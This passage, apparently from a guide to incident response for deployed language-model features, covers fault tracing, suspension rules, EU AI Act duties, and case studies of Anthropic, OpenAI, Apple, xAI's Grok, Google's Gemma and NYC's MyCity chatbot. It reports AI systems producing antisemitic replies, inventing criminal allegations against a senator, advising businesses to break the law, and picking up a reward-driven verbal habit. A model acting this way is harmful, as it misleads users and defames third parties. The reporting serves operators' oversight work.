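The 0.8% and 16% in this example come from Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, one of three faults that overlapped:

| Fault | Models affected | Where | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers for long inputs | Sonnet 4 | All platforms, at very different rates | From 5 August; fix began 4 September |
| Improbable tokens given high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own API | 25 August–2 September; Opus models until 28 August |
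| Likeliest token dropped | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own API | From 25 or 26 August; removed from Haiku 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September |

Anthropic gives both dates for the start of the third fault. Sonnet 4 may have had all three faults in the last days of August, with symptoms that included weaker answers, Chinese characters and errors in code. Some users had constant trouble while others had none, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

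Comparing models and platforms separates the causes. Haiku 3.5 had only the third fault, and Anthropic first saw it there. Engineers later noticed that complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but removed the change there too as a precaution. The second fault never appeared on Bedrock or Vertex AI, which narrows the search to servers that only Anthropic's own API used. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. A customer who used Sonnet 4 through both Bedrock and Anthropic could have seen the difference by comparing answers to the same questions.

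The third fault shows why a failure can be hard to reproduce. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. This exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Turning on debugging tools could also change the outcome. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, so an engineer trying a few test questions on their own machine could easily have seen no errors. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

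Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose results vary so much by chance that a moderate decline is hard to see. It also had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change that spread the routing error, but staff did not link the two at first because the change looked routine. A dated list of all changes, including those to infrastructure, would have shown that the two events happened on the same day.

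Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not read the bad replies they were trying to explain. This made the conversations that users did submit unusually valuable. Anthropic's running notice, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

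The notice also shows how long it can take to separate overlapping causes. On 9 September, Anthropic listed two resolved faults and said it was still watching for problems, including reports about Opus 4.1. It added Opus 3 to the notice on 12 September. The full report on 17 September described three faults and confirmed that one had affected Opus 4.1. An operator that stopped after finding two causes would have left Opus 3 users with a faulty model.

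Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, and it added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. That check takes little computation and would have suited the second fault, but it would miss a weaker answer written in good English.

### Three product changes in Claude Code, 2026

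In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Active | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, where users kept the default |
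| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, after more than an hour idle |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

One comparison ruled out a large part of the system early on. Developers who used the models directly through the API had no such problem, so the fault had to lie in Claude Code and the products that shared its software. Among Claude Code sessions, two details could then separate the first two causes. On 1 April, the sessions divided as follows:

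| Session | Lower effort | Lost reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort, no long pause | Yes | No |
| Default effort, resumed after a long pause | Yes | Yes |
| High effort, no long pause | No | No |
| High effort, resumed after a long pause | No | Yes |

The last two rows have the same effort, so comparing them isolates the effect of the lost reasoning. An average over all four rows would have mixed the two faults in proportions that changed from day to day.

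Anthropic lowered the default effort because some users had complained that high effort made the program seem to freeze, and it accepted slightly worse results in internal tests for much shorter waits. The tests had not measured how much users would mind the worse results. Anthropic added notices to show users that they could change the setting, but most kept the default. The company reversed the change after users said they preferred better answers.

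An ordinary programming error caused the loss of reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can refer to why it made each edit. To make resuming an idle session cheaper, engineers wrote code to delete the older reasoning once, but it ran again on every later turn. The model then repeated itself, forgot decisions and made odd choices of tool. Each deletion also made the servers reprocess text they would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes explains complaints about usage limits running out too fast. A chart of cost per turn, split by whether a session had been idle, might have exposed the error sooner.

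This error passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in old sessions, which tests rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid the error in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

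The system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the word limits.

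A drop on one test out of many could be due to chance, a problem that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure addresses. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, though the models may share quirks on the same questions. Removing one line is also easy, so Anthropic did not need much certainty. An operator needs a large test to detect such a drop reliably. If a model solves 70% of tasks, a fall of three percentage points equals two standard errors only with about 1,900 tasks per version. Comparing the two versions task by task on the same set can reduce that number.

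InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first towards editing code immediately. InfoQ notes that the symptoms match Anthropic's three causes, although the company has not confirmed all of her claims. Her measure is useful because it doesn't require judging the quality of the code. An operator could chart how often its coding assistant reads a file before changing it.

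*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security company's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks. Two earlier Claude models did so in 50% and 51% of tasks, so the finding is not evidence of a decline. Nolan also reports that many users suspected a shortage of computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and comparing sessions cannot show what motivated the changes.

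Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was active in the latest version of Claude Code. Complaints about sessions in that week must have been caused by an older version, ordinary mistakes or something missing from Anthropic's list. An inventory that records the program's version could show which of those sessions ran an older one.

Anthropic now has more of its staff use the exact public version. It also tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately and continues to measure the effect of individual lines. Changes that could reduce quality go out gradually, after a trial period.

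### OpenAI's goblins

A comparison can show where a behaviour is concentrated without explaining it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit its models developed of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and staff began counting certain verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed the creatures and asked staff to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, and a single mention was harmless.

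A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4. OpenAI divided the mentions by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. One personality, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The instruction to use playful language in Nerdy's system prompt explained part of the pattern, but not why mentions kept increasing from one model to the next or why a third of them occurred outside Nerdy.

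OpenAI suspected that its training was the cause, so it compared replies from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the replies that mentioned these creatures. Comparing replies to the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, can reasonably call for goblins.

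That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit had spread, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The company thinks a feedback loop made this worse, in which some rewarded replies contained goblins, later training used model-written replies as examples, and the model became still more likely to mention goblins. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and further searches found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

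The reward is a likely cause, since it directly favoured the words and mentions rose as training went on. OpenAI did not report the most direct test, which would be to train the same model again without that reward and count how often it mentions goblins. Its claim that the habit spread from Nerdy to other conversations is therefore well supported but not proved.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.4 used the words less once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in the coding tool Codex.

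An operator that had only switched off the affected personality would have seen an improvement and might have stopped investigating, and the goblins would then have returned with the next model.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

These cases support a procedure that the retail group could follow after the alarms on Europe B:

1. **Check the detector.** Score stored replies again. If their scores have changed, the detector may have caused the alarms.
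2. **List every change before the first sign of trouble.** Include routine work on servers and changes by the model's provider, and go back further than the first complaints. Anthropic's routing error began more than three weeks before complaints jumped.
3. **Compare failure rates within each column of the inventory.** Take a similar mix of questions from each segment, so that a server group that handles more returns does not look faulty for that reason alone. Then compare combinations, such as one model on one type of chip. With dozens of comparisons, use Benjamini–Hochberg to choose which differences to pursue.
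4. **Look for segments that separate the suspects.** Haiku 3.5 had only one of the three faults of 2025, and direct users of the API had none of the Claude Code faults of 2026. If the returns chat also runs on Europe A with the same model and prompt, it offers a similar comparison.
5. **Change one thing at a time.** The engineer can send the same 500 test questions to the returns chat on both server groups. If 25 answers fail on Europe A and 60 on Europe B, the gap is four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. The tests should use the version that customers have and realistic conditions, including old sessions and busy servers.
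6. **Undo the suspected cause and keep measuring every segment.** If only some of the affected features recover, there is probably a second fault. If all of them recover, the engineer should still repeat the test on the next model, because a habit learned in training can outlast the setting that produced it.

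## Choosing between a patch, a rollback and a suspension

Tracing a fault can take days or weeks, and customers keep using the feature in the meantime. The operator therefore often has to decide before knowing the cause whether to change the feature, limit it or switch it off.

### From a warning label to withdrawal

The table lists nine responses, from mildest to strongest. The times are rough estimates for a feature on a website.

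| Response | Time to take effect | Main side effect | What the operator needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Hours | Customers soon stop noticing it | A source where customers can check the answer |
| Prompt patch | Minutes to hours | Other replies may change too | Test questions on many subjects |
| Output filter | Hours with an existing detector, weeks without | Blocks some sound replies | A detector with known error rates |
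| Rollback | Minutes to a day | Brings back old faults | An earlier version that still runs |
| Narrower scope | Hours | The chat turns away questions it could have answered | A reliable way to recognise the subject |
| Human handover | Minutes, if staff are ready | Queues and wages | Trained staff who can see the conversation |
| Partial suspension | Minutes | Some customers or subjects lose the feature | Separate off switches |
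| Full suspension | Minutes | Everyone loses the feature | A tested off switch and a fallback |
| Withdrawal | Weeks | Permanent loss of the feature | A replacement, or notice to users |

A stronger response can be faster than a weaker one. The shop may be able to switch off its chat in two minutes, while a careful prompt patch takes an afternoon of testing. It can also combine responses, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it patched GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night and began a rollback the next day.

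A model may not follow a prompt patch. If the shop adds the line "Never promise more than thirty days", the chat may still promise longer, or may start quoting thirty days for faulty goods that have a longer guarantee. Even harmless-looking lines can have side effects, as Anthropic found with the word limits in Claude Code.

Narrowing the scope through the prompt has the same weakness. For a partial suspension, the shop would use software outside the model to send every refund question to a form. That software has to recognise the questions, and a search for the word "refund" would miss "can I get my money back?" Switching off a whole category is easier when the operator can identify it without reading the text, as Apple could with its summaries of news notifications.

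A rollback works only if the old version still exists and the fault began with the update. The provider may have retired the old model, or the help pages may have changed since. If the cause is an outdated help page, the old model will make the same mistake.

An off switch needs regular testing. The shop could turn the chat off during a quiet hour and measure how long model-written replies keep appearing on the website, in the app and in queued emails. The switch should work without the model or its provider, and somebody with authority to use it should be on duty at night. If the feature runs on customers' phones, the switch may not take effect on a phone until that phone next connects.

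The fallback needs enough capacity to handle the suspended replies. If the chat sends 10,000 replies a week and staff take six minutes to replace each one, a full suspension creates 1,000 hours of work a week, enough for about 27 full-time employees. Suspending only the 1,000 replies about refunds would require about three.

### A simple rule for suspension

A small calculation shows how the choice depends on the failure rate. Let b be the value of a sound answer, and let no answer at all be worth zero. A failure costs c more than no answer. If a share p of replies still fail after a patch, the average value of a reply is:

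(1 − p)b − pc

Suspension is better when this is negative, which happens when:

p > b / (b + c)

If c is much larger than b, the limit is close to b/c. It is about 0.5% (1/201) when c = 200b, about 2% when c = 50b and about 0.1% when c = 1,000b.

The operator should apply the rule to the current failure rate as well as the rate it expects after the patch. If a fix will take three days and the current rate is above the limit, the shop can suspend the chat today and restore it once the fix is in place.

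It should also apply the rule to each subject separately. In the earlier sampling example, staff estimated 60 errors in 1,000 refund replies and 90 in the other 9,000. Suppose a sound answer saves the shop and its customer £1 and a wrong one costs them £40, so the limit is 1/41, or 2.4%:

| Subject | Failure rate | Value of sound replies | Cost of failures | Net value per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
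| Refunds | 6.0% | £940 | £2,400 | −£1,460 |
| Everything else | 1.0% | £8,910 | £3,600 | £5,310 |
| Whole chat | 1.5% | £9,850 | £6,000 | £3,850 |

Suspending the refund replies would raise the chat's net value from £3,850 to £5,310 a week, although the chat as a whole is under the limit and worth keeping. The evidence on refunds is fairly strong, because 12 errors in 200 checks give a 95% interval of about 3% to 10% for the error rate. The other replies had two errors in 200 checks, but their true error rate could be as high as 3.6%, so the shop should check more of them before relying on the 1.0% estimate.

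This rule is an illustration, and its result depends on numbers the operator picks. It assumes that every failure does the same amount of harm, that total harm is the sum of these harms, and that the operator knows the failure rate. It also assumes that a customer who gets no answer is no worse off than before, which is often untrue.

### Adjusting the rule for the fallback

Suppose the fallback is worth a to the customer. The limit becomes:

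p > (b − a) / (b + c)

If c stays at 200b, a help page half as useful as a sound answer (a = 0.5b) lowers the limit from 0.5% to 0.25%. A good fallback reduces what users lose during a suspension, so operators have a reason to build one before anything goes wrong.

For people who depend on the feature, a can be negative. A blind customer may rely on a feature that describes photographs of products, and someone in distress may rely on a companionship app. If losing the feature does them three times as much harm as a sound answer does good, a = −3b and the limit rises to 2%. The operator can keep the feature on for people with no alternative, checking the replies they receive more closely, and suspend it for others.

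The fallback can also be wrong. If a chat feature gives a wrong answer about refunds in 6% of cases and staff would give the same answer in 4%, replacing the chat with staff removes only a third of the failures. An operator should measure its staff's error rate before assuming that a handover solves the problem.

### Severe harm, third parties and uncertain rates

The rule works much better for a late parcel than for a dangerous dose of medicine. If a medicines helpline considers avoiding one severe injury worth a million sound answers, the limit is one failure in a million, a rate no operator could measure by checking a sample of replies. The rule also implies that enough convenient answers could outweigh a death. When the harm is severe or irreversible, the helpline should suspend the model's answers on the affected subject after one credible case, without waiting to estimate a rate. It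 could then replace the model's answers about doses with fixed text that a pharmacist has approved.

Third parties need separate treatment because the feature can harm them without benefiting them. For example, a news summary may save readers a few seconds, but a man it names and falsely reports as arrested may lose his job. An operator that counts only its own users' complaints will set c far too low. Even with an accurate c, a positive total would not compensate him, so the operator should set a separate limit for this kind of error.

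Uncertainty about the rate does not by itself call for suspension. If costs add up as the rule assumes, the operator can use the average of the possible rates, but that average can exceed the most likely rate. Suppose a patch has a 70% chance of cutting failures to 0.2% and a 30% chance of leaving them at 1.5%:

0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 1.5% = 0.59%

With a limit of 0.5%, the feature should stay off until the operator has tested the patch, even though the patch will probably work. If testing it on stored questions takes only a few hours, waiting does little harm.

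### When suspension is the better choice

When the cause is unknown, most of the milder measures are less effective. A patch is partly a guess, because the operator cannot tell which line of the prompt to change or which subject to exclude. A rollback can still help if the trouble began soon after an update. If the rollback makes no difference, many causes remain possible, and the affected replies may be hard to separate from the rest.

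Each failed prompt patch makes it more likely that the fault is one that patches cannot fix. Suppose that patches can fix half of all faults, and that each attempt on such a fault works 60% of the time. The first attempt has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance. The real percentages will differ, but an operator should decide in advance how many patches to try while customers are still using the feature.

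Errors that users cannot spot do more harm on average, because more people act on them. A customer who is wrongly but confidently told that she has sixty days to return her shoes may send them back too late, whereas a reply full of stray Thai characters will probably only waste her time. A warning label does little to prevent the first kind of error from misleading her unless it links to the actual policy. Since users rarely report errors they cannot spot, a lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a patch has worked.

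Without a reliable detector, the operator can neither filter the replies nor measure whether a patch has helped. Even a fairly good detector may not work well enough as a filter. The one in the earlier correction example would block about 5% of replies, and more than half of those would be sound. The failures it missed would still make up 0.55% of the replies sent, slightly above the 0.5% limit.

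If a shop does not know why its chat assistant misquotes the returns policy, and customers rarely notice the errors, it will struggle to show that a patch has worked. Suspending the assistant stops the harm before the cause is known. If the shop knows that a recent prompt edit caused the fault and has a detector that catches it, rolling back the edit is usually enough.

### The costs of acting too quickly

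Suspending a healthy feature is also a mistake, and a company with many features could make it often. If the retail group suspended any of its forty features whenever that feature triggered a CUSUM alarm with h = 5, it would take away a working service two or three times a week. An engineer can often rule out a false alarm within an hour by reading the flagged replies and rescoring old ones.

An operator can infer little about the failure rate from one widely shared bad reply, since millions of conversations will produce some strange ones. Unless the harm is severe, the operator should check a random sample of replies before choosing between a patch, a rollback and a full suspension. Suspending the feature only for the affected subject can limit the damage in the meantime.

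When the chat is offline, some customers will wait longer for staff, and others may ask a general chatbot that was not given the shop's policy and makes more mistakes. The operator also stops collecting new conversations, which makes an intermittent fault harder to find. For example, a test server with little traffic might not have reproduced Anthropic's dropped-token fault of 2025.

If every report leads to a shutdown, staff may over time become reluctant to report doubts. A short suspension with a fixed review time reduces this reluctance. For example, the shop could switch off refund replies for four hours and name the person who must then restore them, extend the suspension or choose another response.

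### Evidence for switching a feature back on

An operator should write down the conditions for resuming when it suspends the feature, before pressure to restore it builds. One condition can be a run of clean checks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent random checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

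(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n checks find no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% therefore takes 600 checks without a failure, and 100 would only show that it is below 3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

If the checks do find failures, the operator needs a larger sample to support the same limit:

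| Failures found | Random checks needed for a 0.5% limit |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 1,550 |

The operator should choose the sample size before checking starts. Suppose the shop plans 600 checks, finds one failure and decides to continue to 950. If it always extends the test this way, it will approve a chat with a true failure rate of 0.5% in about 7.5% of cases instead of 5%.

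The formula also holds only if reviewers catch every failure. If they catch 80%, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), and the shop needs 750 clean checks. If they catch half, it needs 1,200. The replies must also be independent, so 600 replies from twenty long conversations provide much less evidence than 600 from separate ones.

This standard is so strict that a chat with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well under the limit, has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 600 checks. Where people depend on the feature, the operator might accept 80% confidence, which needs only about 320 clean checks. For a medicines helpline, it would be hard to justify accepting less than 95%.

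A suspended feature produces no live replies, so the shop has to generate replies to check. It can give the repaired chat stored customer questions, or run it in the background while staff answer the customers. Customers never see the chat's replies in a background run, so the test cannot show how they would respond. This is a serious gap when testing for persona drift, because each customer message depends on the chat's previous reply.

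A random sample may also contain few examples of the original fault. If the error appeared only in conversations that customers resumed after an hour, 600 ordinary questions might include five such cases. The shop should test these cases separately by rerunning the conversations that failed and writing new ones like them. It can then return the chat to a small share of customers, keep the off switch ready and continue checking.

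### Duties under the EU's AI Act

For some features, the law limits the operator's choice. The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers, and both are defined in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. A company that builds a feature on a rented model and runs it under its own brand may well be both.

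The duties to correct, suspend, monitor and report cover only high-risk systems. One category of these systems covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Another category involves products covered by the EU laws in Annex I. The shop's support chat would probably fall outside both categories, but a feature the retail group uses to rank job applicants would probably be high-risk.

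The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to consider its system out of line with the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as defined in Article 79(1), the provider must investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities.

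In the Act, "withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, while "recall" includes disabling a system that deployers already have. Switching off the applicant-ranking tool for existing business customers would therefore count as a recall, even if the provider planned to restore it the following week.

Deployers have less choice, because paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, in its wording of May 2026, requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind in Article 79(1), they must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The paragraph sets no minimum failure rate and makes no allowance for the value of the system's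 correct answers, so a deployer could not rely on the b/c rule to keep such a system running.

The same article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Both measures would help a company decide whether to suspend a feature and later work out what went wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. This monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the risks. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for the plan, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

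Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may submit an incomplete first report. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for serious AI incidents in September 2025.

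After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. A provider should therefore save the model version, prompt, settings and logs before patching. Suspension makes this easier, because it stops the harm while leaving the faulty version intact.

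Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), some providers will report to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, including providers of high-risk systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The same deadlines apply.

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the high-risk rules. In the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Articles 20 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. The postponement clause does not mention the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. But Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for incident reporting, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply before those dates either.

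Even after those dates, the four articles do not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which the Omnibus expanded to include machinery. Systems already in use when the rules begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Language-model features change often, and a court or official guidance may have to settle whether a new model version counts as a significant change.

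The Act leaves EU consumer protection and product safety law in place, so features are still regulated during the delay. A shop cannot treat false promises about refunds as lawful just because its chat feature is not high-risk.

### NIST's voluntary framework

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) offers voluntary guidance for AI systems of any risk level. Under Manage 2.4, organisations should have working mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. They should also assign responsibility for using those mechanisms and make sure the people responsible understand their role.

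Like the EU rules, Manage 2.4 gives no failure rate at which to act. Elsewhere, the framework advises that when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, organisations should safely stop developing or deploying the system until they can manage the risk. For the shop's chat, following Manage 2.4 would mean naming the person who can switch it off, testing the switch, and keeping a fallback ready for customers who need to return shoes.

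## Suspensions in practice

Operators seldom publish the figures needed to apply a rule such as b/(b + c). When they publicly switch off a feature, however, the dates and their statements give some idea of what made each operator act, how long it took, and what had to change before the feature came back.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple's notification summaries reduce several alerts from one app to a single sentence on the user's phone. In December 2024, one shown to some BBC readers falsely stated that the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson had shot himself. The error appeared beside the BBC's logo, as if the broadcaster had written it. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, journalists and social media users also found inaccurate summaries of headlines from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

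The BBC complained to Apple that month. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised a software update to label the summaries as written by AI. Critics said this did not go far enough. A label would have left the false headline on the screen next to the BBC's logo. After a summary of Washington Post stories also contained an error, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in mid-January, about a month after the BBC's complaint.

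Other apps kept their summaries, with some changes. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* reports that Apple put the summary text in italics, added a warning about possible errors to the settings page, and let users turn off summaries for a single app from the lock screen. Apple had therefore combined a partial suspension with a warning label. News was easy to exclude because the phone can identify which app sent an alert.

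Users lost very little from the suspension, because they went back to seeing the original alerts, with headlines that editors had written to be short. This fallback was almost as useful as a correct summary, so under the rule for suspension, even a low failure rate would have justified switching the feature off.

Apple's method of switching off the news summaries was slow, though. The company told Silicon Republic that the change came with its latest beta software releases. People using the ordinary version presumably kept getting the summaries until they installed the finished update. With a remote switch, Apple could have stopped the summaries on most phones the same day.

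Apple set no public condition for bringing the feature back, beyond saying that it was working on improvements. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, wanted it to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No operator can meet that demand. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 summaries without an error would show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. If phones displayed two million news summaries a day (an invented figure), up to 200 of them could still be false.

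Apple restored the summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and released them to all users with the finished version that September, eight months after the suspension. Users now had to switch them on for news and entertainment. The technology site 9to5Mac reported that those who did saw a red warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning, with the advice "Verify information." They could also report a bad summary to Apple. Each news summary had a footer attributing it to Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features.

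It is harder to tell whether the summaries had become more accurate. 9to5Mac thought Apple had improved the underlying models but noted that the company had said little about what changed. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* describes strange summaries in the test version. The visible changes mostly leave readers to check the summaries themselves, and a reader who opens the article to do so loses the few seconds the summary was meant to save.

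### Grok's replies on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who mention it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI traced the behaviour to an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to the company's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes. The update changed code that runs before a post reaches the model, and accidentally brought back old instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that, because of one such instruction, Grok matched the style of whatever post it was answering, including extremist ones.

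Staff noticed unwanted replies on the morning of 8 July. xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update went live and at least three hours after staff first saw the problem. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new system prompt on GitHub.

Two months earlier, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial after an update on 14 May. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised extra checks so that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. After the July incident, US lawmakers asked which checks the company had introduced and whether tests before either update had shown warning signs (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025).

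A review of edits to the prompt could easily have missed the July fault, because the old instructions came in through other code. A hash of the complete text sent to the model would have been more useful, because it would have changed as soon as the update went live and could have alerted an engineer before midnight.

xAI and its owner gave different accounts of the model's part in the episode. The company's apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces in part, described the faulty update as independent of the underlying language model. But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the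 first part of his post.

Both accounts may be partly right. The instruction could have triggered the replies while the model's training supplied their content. xAI could test this by sending the same posts to the model with and without the old instructions. If the model still gave some extremist replies without them, removing the code would have fixed only part of the fault, and another bad prompt could bring the behaviour back. Before restoring a bot after such an incident, an operator should therefore test it on provocative posts as well as ordinary ones.

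### Gemma in Google's AI Studio

Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download. People could also use it in AI Studio, a Google website where developers try out models. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn found that Gemma invented criminal allegations against her and linked to fake news articles as support. She had already questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about similar false claims concerning an activist, and she then sent the company a letter accusing the model of defamation.

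Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but left it available to developers through an API, as Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported on 3 November. Google said it had not intended Gemma for consumers to ask factual questions.

Google therefore closed one route to the model without fixing the fault. If the shop's gift finder had used Gemma through the API, it would have been as likely to invent an allegation after the removal as before. Google could not change or withdraw copies that people had already downloaded. The removal did make it less likely that someone without technical knowledge would mistake Gemma for a reference tool, which is a benefit if Google was right about how the confusion arose.

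Google's explanation also gave no obvious condition for restoring access to Gemma. If the problem was how people used the model, reducing its rate of invented claims would not be enough. Google would have to either keep out the users it was not meant for, or accept that they would ask factual questions and test Gemma for that use.

After the removal, Blackburn sent Google a second letter on 21 November, complaining that it had not meaningfully answered her concerns, according to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from her office. A person falsely accused in a model's output may want to know why the model produced the claim and who else read it. An operator can answer only if it has kept suitable logs, and it has none for copies of the model that run on other people's computers.

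### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. In 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and found that it told businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

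The city kept the chatbot online. Eric Adams, then the mayor, said his staff were identifying the problems and would fix them. Staff added a disclaimer telling users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice, improved some answers, and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would accept. The disclaimer contradicted the chatbot's purpose, since a business owner who asks whether she may keep part of her workers' tips is asking for legal advice.

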